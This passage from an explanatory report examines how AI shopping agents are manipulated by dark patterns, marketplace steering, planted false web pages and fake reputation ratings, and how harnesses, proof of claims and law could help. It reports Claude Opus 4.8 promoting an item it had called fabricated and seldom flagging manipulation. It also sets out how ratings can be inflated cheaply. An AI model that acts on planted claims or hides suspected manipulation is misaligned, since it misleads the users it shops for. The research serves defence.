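| GPT-4o | 78.5% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.6% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.0% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3% | 20.8% |
| o3, low reasoning effort | 59.6% | 36.5% |
| People | 31.0% | 81.0% |

Without the dark patterns, every agent completed at least 98 per cent of the tasks, so lack of skill doesn't explain these results. The gap between agents and people was widest for social proof, such as a notice that many others are viewing an item. Social proof worked on people 18 per cent of the time and on five of the six agents about 90 per cent.

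This table doesn't fit Cuvin and colleagues' conclusion that more capable models are easier to manipulate. Among the first four agents, which all used the same browsing software, the oldest model, GPT-4o, did worst and GPT-5 did best. o3 did better still, though with different software.

The evidence for the trend comes from separate experiments that varied one model's reasoning and another's size. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of triggering dark patterns rose from about 38 to 71 per cent when its reasoning limit increased from 256 to 16,384 tokens (short pieces of text). For Qwen2.5-VL, the rate rose from 44 per cent with 3 billion parameters to 74 per cent with 72 billion.

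### Agents that fail before they reach the trap

An agent has to get far enough into a task to meet the trap. If it does so with probability $r$, and then triggers the trap with probability $s$, the measured rate is

$$\text{rate} = r \times s.$$

A better agent has a higher $r$, so its measured rate can rise even if its judgment, $s$, stays the same.

The weakest models that Cuvin and colleagues tested clearly avoided some dark patterns only because they failed outright. Nemotron Nano 12B triggered 23 per cent of the patterns, compared with 65 per cent for GLM-4.5V, but Nemotron failed in 70 per cent of its runs and GLM in 10 per cent. In the remaining runs, Nemotron triggered the pattern 78 per cent of the time and GLM 72 per cent. When the researchers gave GLM only the coordinates of the clickable elements, it triggered just 7 per cent of the patterns because it failed in all its other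 runs.

A similar check is possible for the experiments on size and reasoning, although they don't report outright failures. A run can both complete the task and trigger the pattern, so the share of runs with at least one of these outcomes is no more than the two rates added together, or 100 per cent if the sum is higher. Dividing the triggered rate by that maximum gives the lowest possible value for the last column:

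| Model | Triggered | Completed | Triggered, among runs with either outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 43.8% | 11.7% | at least 79% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 73.7% | 38.6% | at least 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 256 tokens | 38.5% | 16.4% | at least 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2,048 tokens | 57.7% | 38.5% | at least 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 16,384 tokens | 71.2% | 26.9% | at least 73% |

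The small Qwen model triggered the pattern in most of the runs where it achieved anything, so the results don't show that the large one had worse judgment. The same is true when comparing Gemini at 256 tokens with Gemini at 16,384. But Gemini completed fewer tasks and triggered more patterns at 16,384 tokens than at 2,048, which is hard to explain by it getting further through the tasks.

Longer reasoning sometimes seems to backfire. On one site, a pop-up urged visitors to buy a particular air fryer before it was gone forever. With 256 reasoning tokens, Gemini dismissed this as marketing and chose another air fryer. With 16,384, it also closed the pop-up, but later reasoned that the promotion might be a clue that the product was worthwhile, and bought it. Raising o3's reasoning effort from low to high increased the rate only slightly, from 67 to 70 per cent.

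Warnings helped somewhat. Describing common dark patterns in the prompt lowered the average rate for the first four agents from 75 to 63 per cent. Naming the type of pattern on the site lowered it to 46 per cent, though the test always gave the agent the right type. When asked to detect the patterns themselves, the same models succeeded in only 63 to 73 per cent of tasks.

### A marketplace with its own favourites

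In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested steering by the marketplace instead of by the sellers. They built nine realistic shopping sites, including a general store, a grocery service and a short-term lodging site. In each of the 52 main tasks, the user states some requirements and preferences, and exactly one of about 70 products is best on all of them.

The marketplace promotes six other products using eight methods common on real sites, such as sponsored slots, favourable ranking and low initial prices that leave out the cost of options the user asked for. All the information is true, and the agent can find it before buying. The earlier defences drop sellers for exaggerating, so they would not help here.

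Li and colleagues also ran every task without steering, keeping the request and products the same. Across models from five companies, agents bought the best product 78.6 per cent of the time without steering and 17.3 per cent with it. Purchases of the promoted products rose from 1.3 to 62.8 per cent. Even for the most robust of the five, GPT-5.6-Sol at low reasoning effort, steering reduced purchases of the best product from 91.0 to 53.8 per cent.

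These figures don't estimate how often shopping agents fail on real sites. The promoted products never included the best one, so an agent could have done well by refusing to buy anything promoted. On a real site, that would sometimes mean rejecting the best product.

The researchers tested each method separately on GPT-5.6-Sol in the general store, where the model had chosen correctly every time without steering. Sponsored slots alone reduced its accuracy to 63 per cent, favourable ranking to 75 per cent and delayed prices to 83 per cent. Each of the other five methods lowered it by ten percentage points or less. With all eight methods combined, the model still chose correctly 52 per cent of the time, which suggests that the methods mostly exploit the same weaknesses.

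### More reasoning and a longer catalogue

More capable models generally did better in the general store with all eight methods active. Luna, Terra and Sol are versions of GPT-5.6 in order of size:

| Model | Reasoning effort | Bought the best product | Bought a promoted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Low | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5.5 | Low | 12% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 50% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 48% | 48% |
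| GPT-5.6-Luna | Low | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Low | 12% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Low | 52% | 38% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | High | 90% | 8% |

Luna is another agent that looks resistant because it is weak. It rarely bought a promoted product, but it never bought the best one either. Reasoning improved the larger models substantially, though GPT-5.5 stopped improving after medium effort.

Li and colleagues then gave GPT-5.6-Sol, at high effort, a catalogue of 2,112 products spread over 88 pages. In the matched control it bought the best product 90 per cent of the time. With steering, it bought an acceptable but worse product from the first page in all 50 runs.

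The best product wasn't on the first page in either condition, and the model had filters and sorting in both. The model clearly could find that product, but the steering changed what was on the first page, and that was enough to make it stop there. High effort had protected the model when there were only about 70 products, but searches on real marketplaces often return thousands.

Stronger models have appeared since these tests, so the scores may understate what current assistants can do.

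### Popularity labels and preselected products

Scarcity and popularity cues reduced GPT-5.6-Sol's performance by less than two percentage points in CAVEAT, yet social proof was one of the most effective tricks in DECEPTICON. Differences in the requests, as well as the models, may explain this. If a user specifies a laptop's weight and battery life, a popularity label has no bearing on whether a laptop meets those requirements. But an agent asked only for "the best" air fryer has to decide what that means, and popularity may seem like a reasonable guide.

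In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) studied such an open-ended request by having 3,600 agents buy groceries for a meal with friends. The user gave no preferences, and the agents chose between two products in each of six categories. Some shops preselected a target product, and others labeled it as having the highest customer satisfaction. Without either nudge, agents chose the target product about half the time.

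| | No reasoning | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the preselected product | 92% | 86% |
| Chose the product with the satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

The six models varied widely around these averages. With high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48 per cent of the time, down from 84 per cent, so the preselection no longer had any effect. GPT-5.4 mini chose the product with the satisfaction label 99 per cent of the time, up from 91 per cent.

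We might expect a careful assistant to behave this way. A preselected box provides little information about a product, but a satisfaction label, like a bestseller claim, can be worth following if it is true. The assistant can't tell whether the label is true by reasoning about the product, so it would have to check the label against another source.

### Three ways the agents went wrong

Li and colleagues read 200 of their agents' runs and tested the most common errors in further experiments.

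The agents often stopped searching too early. They looked at one inferior product in 45 of 60 runs but never bought it. When the researchers moved it into a sponsored slot, the agents looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. The slot therefore affected their judgment as well as their attention.

They also gave some preferences more weight than the user had. In one experiment with the large catalogue, the request stated two equally important preferences, such as low weight and long battery life. In 45 of 50 runs, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the product that was best on the first preference among those it had seen. When the researchers reversed the order, it favoured the preference that now came first in 41 of 50 runs. If the order of preferences can decide the trade-off, a site might also be able to influence it by highlighting the feature on which its favoured product does best.

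Finally, in 23 runs, an agent found the best product but rejected it after misreading, forgetting or misjudging a fact. Most often, it confused the listed price with the price to pay. Suppose one laptop is listed at \$800 but costs \$1,050 with the memory the user needs, and another costs \$950 with that memory included. An agent that compares the prices in the search results picks the first and overpays by \$100. When delayed pricing was the only steering method, GPT-5.6-Terra bought, in 35 of 60 runs, a product whose full price was higher than its listed price.

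The first of these errors resembles the first-offer bias in Magentic Marketplace. Stopping at an acceptable option saves time and does little harm if options arrive in random order, but it works badly when a supplier or marketplace chooses the order.

### Making the agent check before it buys

Li and colleagues used these findings to build CAVEAT-Harness. A harness is the software that surrounds a model and lets it operate a browser. Unlike an ordinary harness, this one has the model write down the user's requirements, preferences and any stated priorities before browsing, and the record then stays fixed. Before buying, the model can also call a verification tool that prompts it for evidence that it has covered all the options.

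The evidence has to be something on the page, such as the total number of results or a complete list of page numbers. The agent can exclude a product only if the product fails a requirement, or if another acceptable product is at least as good in every respect and better in one. The agent can't make the purchase if facts about the requirements are missing or conflicting.

With GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort and the large catalogue, the results over 15 runs for each version were:

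| Version | Bought the best product |
|---|---|
| Ordinary harness | 0% |
| Same advice, given only as a prompt | 13.3% |
| Written record only | 6.7% |
| Verification tool only | 66.7% |
| Both parts | 80.0% |

The prompt told the agent to search broadly, keep to the user's priorities and verify before buying. It nearly doubled the number of steps agents took, so extra effort alone doesn't explain the success of the full harness, which multiplied them by 2.3. The verification tool accounts for most of the gain, as expected given that every failure came from stopping on the first page. The written record adds less here, and the gap between 66.7 and 80.0 per cent is only two runs.

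The harness also helped in the smaller catalogue, where it raised GPT-5.6-Terra's rate at low effort from 12 to 67 per cent, compared with 30 per cent with the prompt. In a small test on the lodging site, the harness raised Terra's rate from 17 to 50 per cent.

A weaker model may be unable to follow the procedure. Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4 per cent with the harness, and 23 per cent after the researchers trained it on how GPT-5.6-Sol carried out the steps. The harness therefore becomes more useful as the assistant improves.

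Other software can help smaller models avoid deceptive designs. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026) describes Veer, which changes a web page's state before the agent acts. Veer improved results in all 12 comparisons using GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by 4.8 to 29.4 percentage points.

### If the marketplace responds

Whether the harness scales also depends on how marketplaces react to it. CAVEAT's marketplaces used the same methods on agents with and without the harness, and Li and colleagues leave adaptive platforms to future work.

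A marketplace could try to defeat this harness by hiding both the number of results and the complete list of pages, so that the agent can't prove it has seen everything, as the harness requires. The site could also slow down thorough searches. The simulated sites already show a robot check to any visitor who makes 80 requests in five minutes, and an agent working quickly through 88 pages could trigger it. Few agents triggered it in the experiments, but a real site could set a stricter limit.

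An agent that investigates more also gives sellers more chances to mislead it. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) tested whether a supplier could influence an assistant by planting false web pages about an unfamiliar term that appeared in a listing. Stronger models looked up such terms more often than weaker ones from the same company, and higher reasoning effort generally increased lookups further.

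In simulated searches, the planted information often led Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro to rank the supplier's item higher, while GPT-5.4 mostly ignored it. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes promoted an item even after calling the information fabricated.

When Davidson and colleagues asked the models directly whether the terms were real, most of them almost always identified the invented ones. But the models rarely mentioned possible manipulation while ranking products, and Opus 4.8 did so in at most 10 per cent of cases. Telling an assistant to distrust every unfamiliar term wouldn't solve this. The models were only somewhat better than chance at telling invented terms from real ones that had appeared since February 2026, so such an assistant could also dismiss a genuine warning about a newly discovered hazard.

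## Verified claims, reputation and legal penalties

Marketplaces can help assistants tell true claims from false ones by changing what sellers can credibly say. If honest sellers can prove their claims and dishonest ones can't, assistants no longer have to judge claims by their wording.

### Why silence can expose the worst seller

Suppose three sellers offer tools that complete 90, 60 and 20 per cent of the jobs they receive. A buyer has 100 jobs, each worth \$1 if a tool completes it. If the buyer can't tell the tools apart, a tool picked at random is worth about \$57 on average. Asking the sellers doesn't help if they can lie without consequence, because they will all answer 90 per cent.

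Suppose that each seller can either prove its rate at no cost or stay silent, and that nobody can forge a proof. The best seller proves its rate and charges \$90 instead of \$57. The two remaining sellers complete 40 per cent of jobs on average, so the buyer will pay a silent seller only \$40. The middle seller therefore proves its rate too and charges \$60. Only the worst seller is still silent, so the buyer can infer that its rate is 20 per cent.

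Economists call this unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, shows that it happens even with a single seller whom the buyer has never met. The example is a box that can hold 100 apples, with a label that may be vague but not false. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, the buyer should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. A box with no label is probably empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can withhold facts but not misreport them, and calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

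### When silence stops being informative

Unravelling can stop early if proof is expensive. Suppose an audit costs \$25. The best seller still gains from one, because it keeps \$65 of its \$90. But an audit would raise the middle seller's price by only \$20, from \$40 to \$60, so that seller does better by staying silent. A buyer who pays \$40 for a silent seller's tool gets either 60 completed jobs or 20.

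The buyer may not know how much it costs each seller to prove a claim. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) analyses firms whose disclosure costs vary and are known only to the firm, and finds that this uncertainty can lead firms to reveal bad news as well as good.

Some sellers also stay silent because they are new and have no record to show. If half the sellers of each type are new, the silent group consists of all the new sellers and the worst of the established ones. The group's average success rate is 47.5 per cent, so an established seller with a rate of 20 per cent can stay silent and charge \$47.50, because buyers can't tell it from a new one.

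Buyers may also be too trusting of sellers who stay silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which people disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many recipients weren't sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. In the example with free proof, a buyer who assumed that silent sellers were average would pay \$57 for the worst tool and lose \$37.

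This may be easier to fix in software than in people. An assistant could assume the worst possible value for every missing figure, much as the purchasing check in the previous section blocks a purchase when a required fact is missing. This rule would disadvantage honest newcomers, who might need free trials to build a record.

Even a sceptical buyer learns less if the seller can report only a limited amount. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can take in only $k$ facts, the seller can be expected to report the $k$ most favourable. Suppose a tool does ten kinds of job, but its listing has room for only three success rates and shows 95, 93 and 90 per cent. The buyer can conclude only that the other seven rates are no higher than 90 per cent.

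### Refunds instead of proof

Grossman shows that a warranty can replace proof when a quality is hard to prove before a sale but easy to observe afterwards. Suppose each seller charges \$1 per job and refunds it if the job fails. If the best seller succeeds at 90 of 100 jobs and the worst at 20, they keep \$90 and \$20, and the buyer doesn't need to know which is which. If each job costs 30 cents to run, the worst seller loses \$10 and has a reason to leave the market.

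Grossman was surprised that sellers don't use warranties more. One difficulty is that both sides have to agree on whether a job failed. The model assumes that buyers can't affect this, but a dishonest buyer could report false failures to get free work. A dishonest seller could close its account before paying any refunds, unless the marketplace holds the money.

### Passing the test without being good

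Proof of a claim covers only what someone measured. In the tool market described earlier, Tang and colleagues checked only that each value a tool returned was valid, so a tool that returned last month's price would probably have passed. A vendor who knew the targets in advance could also store the answers and get a perfect score without improving the tool for any customer.

A marketplace can publish how each tool performs on real jobs instead of using fixed tests, but a vendor can then pose as a customer and hire its own tool. If the tool has completed 200 of 1,000 genuine jobs, the vendor can raise its recorded success rate from 20 to 90 per cent by adding 7,000 easy jobs that all succeed. The vendor pays itself for these jobs, so its only costs are the marketplace's fee and the computing.

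AI verifiers can fail if they rely on a tool's own description of what it did. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) kept each tool's result the same and compared misleading wording with clear wording. With clear wording, agents made far fewer unsupported claims about how much the tool had covered and how certain the result was. AI verifiers also reversed their verdicts on the same false answers. In a control test on scope and completeness, verifiers rejected every false answer when they were given the verified facts and asked directly whether the answer was correct. Checks should therefore use evidence from logs that the supplier doesn't write.

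Qualities that nobody measures may get worse. If a store publishes success rates but nothing about data protection, a vendor with ten hours to spend on its tool will gain more customers by raising the success rate than by improving data protection. A buyer who looks only at the verified success rate might get a more reliable tool that leaks customer data.

### What tool registries check

Many AI agents connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The official MCP Registry checks that publishers own the names they publish under, but leaves security scanning of the code to others. Under the registry's *Moderation Policy*, maintainers remove malware, spam and servers that don't work, but keep low-quality servers and those with security vulnerabilities. The policy advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

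The policy's definition of spam includes servers with "a description stuffed with marketing copy and an unrelated implementation". This might cover a contact database described as a product scraper, but probably not a working scraper whose description lists a few fields it doesn't return.

Several proposals would add stronger checks. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) would have publishers sign a record of each tool's definition and version, and have agents compare the tool with this record before every call. An agent would then notice if a contact database had turned into a product scraper since its approval. But because publishers sign their own records, a valid signature shows that the listing hasn't changed, not that it was accurate.

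In *Cartograph*, Agyemang, Agyare and colleagues (2026) instead stop publishers from writing the text that determines their ranking. The organisation running the agents generates its own descriptions of the tools, signs them and uses only those descriptions to rank the tools. In a test with 374 tools and 49 requests that the researchers wrote, the right tool appeared in the top five 82 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for keyword matching.

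This makes persuasive wording less useful, but the test measured how well the system found tools, not how well it resisted dishonest publishers. The language model that writes the descriptions may use the publisher's text as a hint, so it could repeat a false claim in different words. Agyemang and colleagues also caution that their signature doesn't show that a tool is safe to run.

*TessIndex* (2026) proposes a registry that would verify what agents and tools claim to do and store receipts in a tamper-resistant form. The quality of the tests would limit how useful the receipts are.

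The ERC-8004 standard, which launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026, also provides for independent checks of AI agents' work. It has separate registries for identities, reputations and these checks. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the standard on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. About 173,000 agents had registered by then. But the researchers found no live version of the registry for independent checks, so buyers could consult only the reputation scores.

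### Reputation when identities are cheap

ERC-8004 doesn't allow owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening a new account. Reviewers don't have to show that they used the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 per cent of ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

The standard also accepts almost any number as a rating. If an agent has $n$ ratings with an average of $m$, a single rating of

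$$v = (n+1)\tau - nm$$

moves the average to any target $\tau$. For example, an agent with 100 ratings averaging 60 can reach 95 with one rating of 3,595.

If no rating could exceed 100, the same agent would need

$$k = \frac{n(\tau-m)}{100-\tau} = \frac{100 \times 35}{5} = 700$$

top ratings. The median cost of submitting a rating on Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains, was \$0.0027, so all 700 would cost about \$1.90. Using the median score instead of the average would make this particular attack cheaper still, because 101 fake ratings would outvote the 100 genuine ones for about 27 cents.

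Most attacks would need far fewer ratings. Xiong and colleagues found that one extra top rating could raise a typical agent's score above 90. On Base, the median payment volume per agent was \$0.70, about 259 times the cost of that rating.

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing which account first funded each reviewer's account. They flagged between 59 and 91 per cent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Removing the flagged reviewers' ratings would leave 16 per cent of rated agents on Ethereum and 87 per cent on Base with no ratings. A shared funder doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts, since an app could fund many real users. But groups of these reviewers also moved from agent to agent giving similar scores with the same labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion.

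Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring evidence of a payment or task, limiting the influence of accounts with the same funder, and making influence more expensive when more money is at stake. They haven't tested these changes. Requiring evidence of payment would stop free ratings, but a seller could still pay itself from another account. With a 5 per cent marketplace fee, \$1,000 of fake trade would cost the seller \$50.

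Another approach limits how much a buyer can lose to a seller with a false reputation. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a buyer who relies on a global score may risk any amount on a seller with fake supporters. It proposes a network in which agents set limits on how much they trust each other. Fake identities can raise their limits for one another, but not the limits that honest agents set for them. If honest agents extend a total of \$50 of trust to a group of fakes, creating a thousand more won't increase that amount. Honest newcomers would also trade little until an established agent trusted them.

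### The US rule on fake reviews

Legal penalties can make lying expensive even when a false review costs almost nothing to write. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, adopted a rule on consumer reviews in August 2024. It took effect that October, as Gennaro reported in *FTC Warns 10 Companies About Their Consumer Reviews* (2025).

The rule bans fake reviews, incentives that depend on a review being positive or negative, reviews by insiders who don't disclose their connection to the business, and the suppression of negative reviews, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. Amazon sellers who offered refunds for five-star reviews would break it. The FTC can seek penalties of up to \$53,088 per violation directly in federal court, according to the National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026).

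Public enforcement began on 22 December 2025, when the FTC sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to BCLP's *Early Reviews Are In*. The FTC objected to practices such as paying employees to ask friends and family for five-star reviews, and getting reviews from people who had never used the product. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) notes that the FTC warned of lawsuits if the companies don't comply, but that the letters aren't findings of liability.

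A penalty of this size could deter sellers even if the FTC caught few of them. Suppose a fake review earns a seller \$50 and the seller expects to pay the maximum penalty if caught. A chance of about 1 in 1,060 of being caught would make the review unprofitable.

But a company can't lose more than it has. A company that owns \$100,000 and gains \$50,000 by buying 1,000 fake reviews faces a maximum penalty of \$53 million, but it can pay at most \$100,000. The chance of being caught therefore has to exceed 50 per cent to deter it. Better tools for writing fake reviews could also lower that chance. The threat will be weaker still for sellers that US courts can't easily reach.

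The rule also covers only part of what sellers do. A false claim about a feature in a vendor's own tool listing isn't a consumer review, though general laws against deceptive business practices may apply to it. It is less clear how the rule would treat ratings that AI agents give one another.

### Who should be responsible

Marketplaces can best keep performance records because they can observe jobs from many customers. One set of records can serve every buyer, and vendors don't each have to pay for an audit. Marketplaces can also hold money for refunds and make new accounts expensive to open.

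However, a marketplace may earn money from fake trade or from promoting worse products. Accurate records wouldn't prevent the steering described in the previous section, where all the product information was true. A duty to test every listing could also be too expensive for small registries. The MCP Registry, for example, is a community project with few moderators and might have to exclude small vendors to comply.

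Making suppliers liable puts the cost on those who gain from false claims and usually know the product best. Even vendors who never asked for exaggeration would have a reason to check what their selling agents write. Grossman's argument relies on a ban on lying, but he is wary of laws that require sellers to disclose everything relevant. Sellers who fear lawsuits over omissions may disclose so much that buyers can't find the facts that matter. An assistant can read more than a person, but it would still have to decide which facts matter.

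Developers of AI models are easier to identify than thousands of vendors. If a developer ran the honesty tests for selling agents that Tang and colleagues propose, one improvement to its model could affect every vendor using it. But vendors could switch to a less honest model or train their own, and the developer often can't know whether a product claim is true.

Developers of popular buyers' assistants could give sellers a reason to pay for proof by having the assistants give no weight to unproved claims. But the assistants would then undervalue good products whose qualities are hard to test, and a developer that earns commission from merchants might not want to turn away merchants who lack proof.

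Unravelling needs all three parties: marketplaces can make proof easy to provide, legal liability can discourage forgery, and developers can design assistants to treat missing proof as a bad sign. There is a strong case for starting with marketplaces, because assistants and courts can't use records that nobody kept. But if a marketplace earns money from the sellers it measures, an independent auditor would need to check those records.
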